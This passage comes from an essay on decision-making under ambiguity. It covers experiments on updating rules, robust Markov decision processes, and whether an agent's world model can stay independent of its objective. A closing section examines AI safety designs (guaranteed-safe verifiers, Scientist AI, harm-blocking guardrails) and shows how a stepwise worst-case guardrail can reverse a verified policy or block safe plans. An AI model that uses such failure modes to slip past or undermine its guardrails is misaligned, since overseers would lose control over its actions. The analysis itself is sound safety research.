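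Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among the 22 of them who had started with the hedge, 17 switched to red after the message and only four kept to their plan. Only about a tenth of the ambiguity-neutral subjects who had started with the hedge switched to red. These results suggest that prior-by-prior updating describes ambiguity-averse people better than Hanany and Klibanoff's rules do.

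However, 43 of the 157 subjects named red for both odd and even cards, even though the hedge gave them a better known chance of winning. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that these subjects took a shortcut, since the loss was worth only 5 cents and the hedge is harder to understand. The subjects may instead have reasoned one stage at a time. An agent with a rectangular set for learning odd or even first would treat the two mixes of colours as unrelated, so it would see no hedge and name red both times. Of the 19 ambiguity-averse subjects who satisfied both conditions, 18 had made this choice. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

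Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, asked 115 subjects in Heidelberg whether they would give up money to bet on a drawn ball without being told its color. Each of two boxes held 21 balls. Five were green and marked 1, five were blue and marked 2, and each of the other 11 was either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. A bet on the numbers 3 and 4 wins on exactly 11 balls. Once someone learns that the drawn ball is green, the bet wins only on a 3, and the number of 3s is unknown.

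Subjects could bet on one box without knowing the ball's colour, or on the other after being told the colour. A win paid €10 and a loss paid €4. The bet with the colour announced paid €0.50 more, win or lose. The experimenters paid each subject for one of their five choices.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Gave up the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Neutral | 68 | 37 (54%) |
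| Seeking | 8 | 4 (50%) |

Kops and Pasichnichenko calculate that a risk-neutral maxmin agent who thinks there are between four and seven 3s and updates prior by prior would need €0.48 to accept the message. An agent with a slightly wider range would give up the bonus. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would plan to take the bonus and stick to that plan. Ambiguity-averse people's behaviour therefore again fits prior-by-prior updating better, this time combined with the foresight of sophisticated choice.

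More than half of the neutral subjects gave up the bonus, although an agent with a single prior never would, so something other than ambiguity aversion must explain much of the result. The test also doesn't quite measure refusal to listen, because subjects had already heard the colour when they chose between the two bets.

Disappointment aversion or a general dislike of complexity could produce such behaviour. In the published version of *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops report that neither avoidance of complexity nor messages of ambiguous reliability could reproduce their results. They conclude that information has negative value when it makes hedging impossible.

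### When the message may be false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested messages of ambiguous reliability on 91 Princeton undergraduates. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, then sent the subject a message naming the ball's colour. The message was true or false depending on a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of two kinds. Subjects priced a $20 bet on a colour of their choice, with and without the message, by comparing it with sure amounts. The experimenters paid subjects for one randomly chosen question.

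Updating every prior causes dilation here, as it did with the report on the coin and the boxing match. Maximum likelihood updating does the same, because every prior gives each message a probability of 1/2. Under either rule, a maxmin agent should value the bet less after any message.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Valued the bet less after the message | No change | Valued it more |
|---|---|---|---|
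| Averse (35) | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral (37) | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking (17) | 12% | 29% | 59% |

The typical ambiguity-averse subject had valued a bet on an urn of unknown composition at $2.50 less than the same bet on the 50–50 urn. If these subjects had been as cautious about the bag of chips, updating every prior would have lowered their valuations by about the same amount, but the median change was zero.

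Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two explanations. The first is that people follow Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. A plan to bet on the same colour regardless of the message is worth 1/2 under every prior, so an agent that keeps to this plan has no reason to lower its valuation. The second is that people ignore a message when it can only hurt them. When the urn itself was ambiguous, many ambiguity-averse subjects did respond to messages, and more of them raised their valuations than lowered them.

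The second explanation fits the other experiments better. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would have kept the hedge in Rotterdam and taken the bonus in Heidelberg, and most ambiguity-averse subjects did neither. But people might update every prior on a plain fact, such as that the card is odd, and disregard a message that may be a lie. That would also explain why Pasichnichenko and Kops's result did not appear with unreliable messages. This is a guess made to fit the results, and testing it would require giving the same subjects both kinds of message.

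### When the strength of the evidence is unclear

People may also know which conclusion a message supports but not how strongly it supports it. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, studied this with 154 subjects in Toronto and a $20 prize. An urn held either nine red balls and one black or nine black and one red, with equal chances. Subjects picked a colour to bet on and stated the known chance of winning that they considered as good as that bet. They then did the same for each possible colour of a ball drawn from a second urn, which held the same ten balls plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones.

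The control group had five extra balls of each colour. The other group had either none or 45 of each, and subjects didn't know how likely each case was. Drawing a red ball raises the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.82 if there are no extra balls, but only to 0.53 if there are 45 of each.

A Bayesian's two answers after the draw average to the answer before it. In the control group, 50% of subjects came within 2.5 percentage points of this, compared with 32% of those who faced the ambiguous draw. The difference is statistically significant and is evidence against the view that people act on a single prior.

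The experiment only weakly supports cautious updating of every prior. A maxmin agent that considered both versions of the second urn would value a bet on red at 0.53 after a red ball and at 0.18 after a black one, an average of about 0.36. The share of subjects whose average fell below their first answer rose from 20% to 32% when the draw was ambiguous, but slightly more of the subjects who faced that draw (36%) had an average above their first answer. The experiment also doesn't test whether people keep to plans, because subjects gave their first answer without expecting more information.

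In markets, people's reactions to ambiguous news may partly cancel out. Bao, Duffy and Zhu, in *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions, and Asset Prices*, tested the prediction that prices overreact to ambiguous bad news and underreact to ambiguous good news. The effect was strongest when people made individual predictions and weakest in double auctions, where buyers and sellers erred in opposite directions.

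A 2017 study by Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and three co-authors used newly listed stocks, which have no trading history. As subjects saw more of a stock's performance, the beliefs of ambiguity-averse subjects came close to those of ambiguity-neutral subjects. This suggests that the dispute over update rules can matter less in practice as people learn, but it doesn't show which rule people follow, since several rules allow ambiguity to shrink as evidence grows.

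### What else could explain the choices

The experiments that compare plans with later choices had few ambiguity-averse subjects, with 46 in Mannheim and 51 in Rotterdam. Only 22 of the 51 in Rotterdam chose the hedge that makes the test informative. About a quarter of all subjects in each experiment were ambiguity-neutral and satisfied both conditions, as an agent with a single prior would.

Some choices may reflect confusion. In Mannheim, 13 of the 84 subjects violated both conditions, a pattern that does not follow from any of the theories. Epstein and Halevy excluded 25 of their 154 subjects, mostly for answers that they attribute to confusion, such as valuing a bet on red less after a red ball than after a black one. Among the remaining subjects who faced the ambiguous draw, 16 of the 32 who handled two-stage odds correctly were close to Bayesian, compared with six of the other 37. A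 similar gap in the control group, where subjects knew all the odds, suggests that trouble with multi-stage odds explains part of the behaviour.

Confusion can't fully explain how people respond to ambiguous messages, though. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, found that these messages had a significant effect on subjects who were good at Bayesian updating.

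Suspicion may also explain ambiguity aversion, because someone else usually knows what is in the urn when the subject doesn't. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* reports that subjects preferred the ambiguous bet when experimenters removed this difference in information but left the ambiguity. This supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that the Ellsberg choices come from a habit that works well outside the laboratory. Bleichrodt and colleagues guarded against suspicion by letting subjects pick their own colours and having a participant who didn't know the payoffs fill each bag.

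The way subjects are paid can also hide what experimenters want to measure. If subjects are paid for one randomly chosen answer, they can hedge across questions, for example by betting on red in one and black in another. *Randomize at your own Risk* examines this problem with more than 400 subjects. Epstein and Halevy cite strong evidence that people don't treat such questions in isolation.

Asking for a plan may change the later choice, because a subject who has just written down "blue if odd" may repeat it to appear consistent. In Mannheim, all four questions were on one sheet, so subjects could easily have made their answers match. Doing so would have made plans look more stable than they are, so it can't explain why so many subjects broke them.

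Keeping the later choice secret avoids some of this influence, but it also prevents subjects from planning around that choice. In the Rotterdam experiment, subjects didn't know they would choose again. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't distinguish people who fail to foresee a change of mind from those who would foresee it and adjust, or from those who would feel bound by a plan they knew they had to carry out.

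### From behaviour to a norm

These results show how people update, but not how they should. Half of Epstein and Halevy's control group departed from Bayes' rule when they knew every probability, yet few theorists would count that against the rule.

We need a further premise to draw a norm from such experiments, such as that a choice is reasonable if the person still makes it after understanding its consequences. Siniscalchi uses a similar idea to defend preferences that survive reflection. An experimenter could apply this premise in Rotterdam by showing the 17 subjects who switched to red that they had given up a better plan, then asking whether they wanted to change the plan, the later choice or neither. Ellsberg did something like this informally for the original urn choices. If people settled on different answers, the premise would allow more than one way of updating.

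## Can an agent's world model be kept separate from its objective?

Engineers often build a decision-making system from three parts. One part learns a probability model of the world and updates it as data arrive, another holds the objective, and a planner uses both to choose an action. Users with different objectives can then share one model. An engineer can also check the model's predictions against data, or correct a mistake in the objective, without retraining the rest. The design may lose these advantages if the right way to update the model depends on the objective.

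### What the planner needs from the past

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent receives a reward at each step and maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is below 1.

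In a *partially observable* MDP, the agent can't see the state. It sees only observations that depend on the state, so it keeps a probability distribution b over the states it might be in. After it takes action a and sees observation o, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ b(s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to sum to 1. The rewards do not appear in this formula.

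The planner needs no other information about the past. After a history h, the expected future reward of any plan is

Σₛ P(s | h) × (expected reward of the plan from state s),

because once the state is given, earlier events make no difference to what happens next. Rewards that the agent has already received are the same for every plan. Two histories that lead to the same posterior therefore have the same best plans under every reward function. If an engineer replaces the reward function halfway through, the planner can continue from the stored posterior. It will act just as it would have if it had had the new rewards from the start and seen the same history.

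This argument assumes that the state includes everything the objective depends on. A robot that earns a reward for visiting two rooms must remember which ones it has visited, and a model built for another task may leave that out. The argument also doesn't show that planning is computationally easy. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent with one distribution over several possible MDPs faces an NP-hard problem if the true MDP stays fixed.

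### Where a credal set breaks the design

An agent can also store a credal set without referring to its goals. The urn agent's set represents an urn with 40 black balls and between 30 and 50 red ones, regardless of how much a yellow ball would pay. The difficulty starts when the agent updates this set and discards the original.

As the urn example showed, the worst prior for a plan depends partly on the plan's payoffs outside the observed event E. Prior-by-prior updating keeps only the conditional probabilities given E. It drops the probability each prior gave to E and the expected payoff outside E, and only the second of these depends on the agent's goals. The planner needs both to work out which prior is worst for the whole plan.

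This example adapts one from Grand-Clément's notes. A power company tosses a fair coin to decide whether a robot will run its solar field or its reservoir today, and the robot learns which before it acts. The chance of rain, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. At the solar field, the robot has no decision to make and earns k if the day is dry. At the reservoir, it can keep the gates shut, which earns nothing, or open them, which earns 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't.

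If the robot plans to open the gates with probability z, its expected reward is

½ · k(1 − p) + ½ · z(2p − 1).

This is linear in p, so the worst case is always either certain rain or no chance of rain. The robot gets (k − z)/2 if the day is sure to be dry and z/2 if it is sure to be wet.

| Reward k for a dry day at the solar field | Best plan for the reservoir | Guaranteed reward | Choice after prior-by-prior updating | Guaranteed reward |
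|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep shut | 0 | Keep shut | 0 |
| 1 | Open half the time | 1/4 | Keep shut | 0 |
| 2 | Open | 1/2 | Keep shut | 0 |

The robot learns nothing about the weather from being at the reservoir, so its range for p stays at 0 to 1. The worst case for opening the gates is now −1, so the robot keeps them shut in every row.

Suppose an engineer starts the robot with k = 0, the robot finds itself at the reservoir, and the engineer then raises k to 2. This doesn't change the rewards at the reservoir, so a planner that uses only the updated set keeps the gates shut. A robot that started with k = 2 would have planned to open them, because open gates earn reward in exactly the weather that is bad for the solar field. That plan is worth 1/2 whatever the chance of rain.

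Goal-dependent updating doesn't make it safe to swap the robot's objective. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's largest rule, the robot would keep the full range of 0 to 1 when k = 0 but only 1/2 to 1 when k = 2. An infra-Bayesian robot would store an offset of 0 for every p when k = 0 and 1 − p when k = 2. In either system, what the robot stored for one objective can lead it to the wrong action under the other.

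### Robust Markov decision processes

In planning research, this problem arises in *robust* MDPs, where the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some *uncertainty set* and judges each policy by its lowest expected reward over that set. J. K. Satia and Roy Lave introduced such MDPs in 1973.

In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve them efficiently when Nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem extended this in 2013 to sets that are independent across states but may link the actions available in one state. The first kind of set is (s,a)-rectangular and the second is s-rectangular. If an s-rectangular set is also closed and convex, the best guaranteed value from each state satisfies

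V(s) = max over π, min over P { Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] },

where π gives the probability of each action in state s and P ranges over the transition probabilities allowed there. A planner can begin with any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. It needs only the current state, not the history. With an (s,a)-rectangular set the best policy never has to randomise, but with an s-rectangular set it may.

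Convexity matters because it can remove the agent's reason to learn. Another of Grand-Clément's examples can be retold with two buttons, one of which always leads to a prize of 1 while the other never does. The agent presses a button every second period and doesn't know which one works. If γ is 0.9, choosing by coin toss every time guarantees an expected discounted reward of about 2.37. Tossing a coin only for the first press, then using the button that the result shows to work, guarantees about 4.29. But if Nature can also give the buttons any success rates that sum to 1, the worst case is that each works half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn and can do no better than 2.37. By contrast, an agent that thinks each button is equally likely to be the one that always works can still find out which it is.

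The agent can also ignore the history if Nature can choose new probabilities at every step, independently for each state. Grand-Clément shows that the agent can then replace its uncertainty set with the smallest s-rectangular set containing it and use a policy that depends only on the current state. A modular planner is right for this game, which is Grünwald and Halpern's second game, where the bookie moves after the agent's observation.

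When the probabilities stay fixed, rectangularity is nearly indispensable. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed and convex uncertainty sets, only s-rectangular ones give every reward function a single policy that is best from all starting distributions. Whatever values the planner assigns to the next states, a rectangular set has one member that is worst in every state. The reservoir example has no such member, since dry weather is worst at the reservoir and rain is worst at the solar field. Covering every reward function matters because a modular design has to work for objectives that the model's builder did not foresee.

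A builder who can rule out some objectives can use a slightly wider range of uncertainty sets, but this doesn't change how policies are assessed. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study sets in which all the transition probabilities are mixtures of a few shared factors. State-by-state planning works for these sets if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that, in that case, some rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case value.

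### How hard the general problem is

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues that can be pictured as an agent travelling between towns. The agent makes no decisions and earns a reward only at home. The probability of each journey is uncertain, but the probabilities of all journeys into a town must sum to 1, as must those of all journeys out. This rule links the towns, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. The worst case keeps the agent away from home for as long as possible. If the map allows it, the agent visits every other town exactly once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

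Recent work has found other sources of difficulty. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) examines a problem where a planner can evaluate any one policy in polynomial time, but finding the best policy that depends only on the current state and time is NP-hard. Methods that improve a policy by small steps can get stuck at a local optimum. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the repeated calculation that makes rectangular problems manageable has no counterpart for non-rectangular sets.

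A milder kind of caution may not avoid these problems. For example, an agent could put a single distribution over the possible transition probabilities and maximise the return that it is 95% sure to exceed. Benyamine and colleagues study a broad class of such criteria, which depend only on the distribution of returns. They prove that, under a further condition such as continuity, state-by-state planning is generally correct only for the average, the worst case and the best case, and so not for the 95% criterion.

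### Supra-MDPs

Gelb's sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, builds rectangularity into the model. Its fourth part, *Crisp Supra Decision Processes*, defines a *supra-MDP*, in which each state-action pair has its own credal set of distributions over the next state. The planner works backwards from the last step, choosing at each step the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. When the horizon is infinite and losses are discounted, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state.

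The main example is a population of Sumatran tigers that has a 6% chance of dying out each year if conservationists manage it. If they do nothing, the chance is between 8% and 20%, depending on how well connected the groups of tigers are. Over ten years, management gives the tigers a 54% chance of survival, while doing nothing guarantees only an 11% chance.

The supra-MDP allows the unknown chance to change from year to year. This makes no difference for survival, because a 20% chance every year is the worst case whether or not the chance can change. It matters for some other objectives, as it did for the bet on a random walk with a fixed but unknown bias. A bet that an unmanaged population will die out in exactly the second year wins with probability at least 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.074 if the chance is fixed, but only 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 if it can change. How much assuming a rectangular set lowers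 the worst-case value therefore depends on the objective.

A supra-MDP can also be a simplified version of an ordinary MDP. The modeller merges several detailed states into one and gives it every distribution the detailed states could produce, along with all mixtures of these. If a policy's loss is guaranteed to stay below some bound in the simplified model, it also stays below that bound in the full model. The agent can then ignore details it can't describe, but the merged model is useful only for objectives that treat the merged states alike.

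Some infra-Bayesian hypotheses don't fit this form if the agent sees the state. Gelb shows that every hypothesis of the basic kind, which uses only credal sets, fits a partially observable version. The construction achieves this generality by having each state contain a complete environment and the full history of actions and observations. All the ambiguity is about which environment the agent started in, and every later transition has exact probabilities.

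### What each repair stores and computes

An engineer who wants an agent to use a set of priors has four options. The table compares what the agent must keep under each one after evidence arrives.

| Repair | Stored after the evidence | Calculation | If the objective changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a rectangular set | Updated set | One worst case per stage, working backwards | Plan again from the updated set |
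| Carry off-event payoffs forward | Weights and an offset for each extreme prior | Worst case over weights and offsets together | Recompute the offsets |
| Choose a whole policy at the start | The policy | One search over policies for every possible history | Search again from the original set |
| Accept inconsistency | Updated set | A new worst case at every step | Plan again from the updated set |

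The first and last repairs keep the modular design and lead to the same final action in both examples. Under either repair, the urn agent bets on black when yellow pays 1, and the robot keeps the gates shut when k = 2. The repairs differ in what the agent wanted earlier. With a rectangular set, the robot would treat the chance of rain at the solar field as unrelated to the chance at the reservoir, so it would never have planned to open the gates. An agent that accepts inconsistency still sees the better plan in advance, and if it is sophisticated, it may give up some payoff to commit itself to that plan.

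Carrying payoffs forward takes little memory in small problems. The urn agent needs six numbers: two weights and an offset for each of the priors with 30 and 50 red balls. These two priors are enough because every other prior in the set is a mixture of them. But a model with 20 unknown quantities, each between a low and a high value, can have more than a million extreme priors. If the set is rectangular, the agent can store the same model as 40 numbers.

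Whole policies also grow quickly with the number of observations. An agent that acts before each of ten yes-or-no observations needs instructions for 1,023 possible histories, and every further observation roughly doubles that number.

Offsets are also less useful when the objective changes. The robot can easily work out its new offsets because it has no choice to make at the solar field. If it did, a new objective could change what it should have planned to do there, which would change the offsets for the reservoir. The robot would then have to plan again from the beginning, as it would if it had chosen a whole policy.

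One form of separation is still possible. The world model can keep the original credal set and a record of the evidence, neither of which depends on goals. The planner then needs access to both, and to the full objective, including rewards in cases that the evidence has ruled out. An engineer can still build the two parts separately, but the world model can't discard the original set and the evidence record and pass on only an updated set.

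### When the objective is uncertain too

Ambiguity about the objective causes a similar problem even if the agent knows every probability. The mother in Machina's example faces it if she judges a plan by whichever child has the lower chance of getting the treat. To avoid tossing the coin again, she has to count the chance that the losing child had before the toss. Alexander Appel worked out a general way to update objectives of this kind, which requires the agent to know what it would have done in the other cases.

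Uncertain objectives also affect how hard it is to plan. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) considers an agent whose transition probabilities form an (s,a)-rectangular set but whose costs come from a finite list of linked possibilities. Finding a near-optimal policy for this agent is NP-hard. A well-behaved world model therefore doesn't make planning easy if the agent must also guard against the worst of several objectives.

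Minimax regret may look like a way around these problems, since off-event payoffs often cancel. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines the regret of a policy π in a possible MDP M as

V*(M) − V(M, π),

where V*(M) is the value of the best policy for someone who knows that M is the true one. Minimising the highest regret is the same as maximising the lowest value of V(M, π) − V*(M). This is a maxmin problem in which each possible MDP comes with an offset of −V*(M).

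Kosoy has remarked that minimax regret reduces to ordinary maxmin in this way if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. The hypotheses must depend on it because V*(M) does. Converting a regret problem into a maxmin problem therefore puts part of the objective into the world model.

The swap is nevertheless harmless in the reservoir example if the robot judges its options by regret. At the solar field, someone who knew the chance of rain would earn the same as the robot, so k cancels. The robot's regret is z/2 if the day is sure to be dry and (1 − z)/2 if it is sure to be wet. It therefore opens the gates half the time whatever the value of k, both in its plan and after it learns where it is. If the robot also had a choice to make at the solar field, its regret there would matter at the reservoir.

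The probability of the evidence can still cause a reversal, even if the agent has no other choices. In the urn, under this kind of minimax regret, the agent should plan in advance to bet on black with probability 1/2, whatever yellow pays. After the agent learns "not yellow" and updates prior by prior, that probability becomes 9/16. The priors give "not yellow" different probabilities, so rescaling each prior to sum to 1 changes how much its regret counts.

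### When separation costs little

A modular agent that updates prior by prior can lose only so much by departing from its plan. Suppose all payoffs are between 0 and 1, and call p(not E) times the expected off-event payoff the *outside contribution* of a prior p. After learning E, the agent chooses the act with the best worst case over its updated set. Compared with the plan, its guaranteed payoff falls by at most

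(highest p(E) − lowest p(E)) + (highest outside contribution − lowest outside contribution).

To see why, let m be the lowest conditional value of the act the agent chooses. In advance, that act is worth at least the lowest p(E) times m, plus the lowest outside contribution. The planned act has a conditional value of at most m under some prior, so it is worth at most the highest p(E) times m, plus the highest outside contribution. Since m is at most 1, the difference between the two acts' values can't exceed the bound. In the urn with yellow paying 1, the bound is 1/3 and the actual loss is 1/12.

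The loss is therefore zero if all the priors agree on how likely the evidence was and on what the plan was worth elsewhere, as they do for the robot with k = 0. The loss is also zero if one prior is the worst for every plan the agent might choose, as with the tigers' survival, because the agent then behaves as if that were its only prior.

The effect of a loss can also shrink over time. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) considers an agent whose objective is its long-run average reward, in a setting where Nature chooses the transition probabilities once and keeps them. If a learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent can turn that algorithm into an optimal robust policy. In the button example, one wrong press doesn't change the long-run average. Losses matter more if the agent discounts future rewards heavily or can make mistakes it can't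 undo.

A world model that is free of goals also has advantages that can justify some loss. If someone finds an error in the objective, a posterior that depended on it has to be recomputed, while one from prior-by-prior updating is unaffected. People monitoring an agent also need to know what it predicts, and a prediction that changes with the agent's rewards is hard to test against data. These advantages don't require the planner to use only the world model's latest output. An engineer could use the updated set for predictions and give the planner the original set and the evidence.

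### Proposals for safer AI

Some plans for making AI safe rely on a separate world model. In *guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024, one component models the world and another specifies what counts as safe. A verifier must show, with a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the model. The framework can use a single probability distribution or a set of them, and Dalrymple has favoured models that combine probabilities with Knightian uncertainty.

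Updating isn't a problem if the verifier checks a complete policy before anyone uses it, which amounts to choosing the whole policy at the start. The verifier calculates the highest probability of harm over the original set, so the model and the specification can stay separate.

The problem returns if the system repeats the check as evidence arrives. Suppose that losing a bet on the urn counts as harm, that yellow is always safe, and that the chance of harm must not exceed 0.35. Judged in advance, a policy of backing red after "not yellow" passes because it loses on exactly 40 of the 120 balls, while backing black doesn't pass because it could lose on as many as 50. After "not yellow", prior-by-prior updating gives an upper bound on the chance of harm of 4/7 for red and 5/9 for black. A system that then takes the action with the smaller upper bound will choose black, which is the policy the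 verifier would have rejected in advance.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a system with no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Ideally, the weights would come from a Bayesian posterior over the theories. Because that posterior is a single distribution, users with different objectives could all rely on the same answers. The design avoids goal-dependent updating, but as with any single prior, every theory under consideration may be wrong.

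Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. In related work from 2024, Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a more cautious calculation, in which the guardrail uses a theory that is still plausible given the data and makes harm especially likely, rather than an average over theories. The decision to block an action then depends on a worst case, although the posterior over theories remains independent of goals.

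A guardrail that makes this calculation one action at a time is like an agent that updates every prior and accepts inconsistency. It could block the last step of a plan that was safe overall under every plausible theory. The conflict should fade as data rule out more theories, provided the original set includes a true one. Until then, unnecessary blocking may be tolerable if doing nothing is safe. In the reservoir example with k = 2, doing nothing means keeping the gates shut, which lowers the guaranteed reward from 1/2 to 0.
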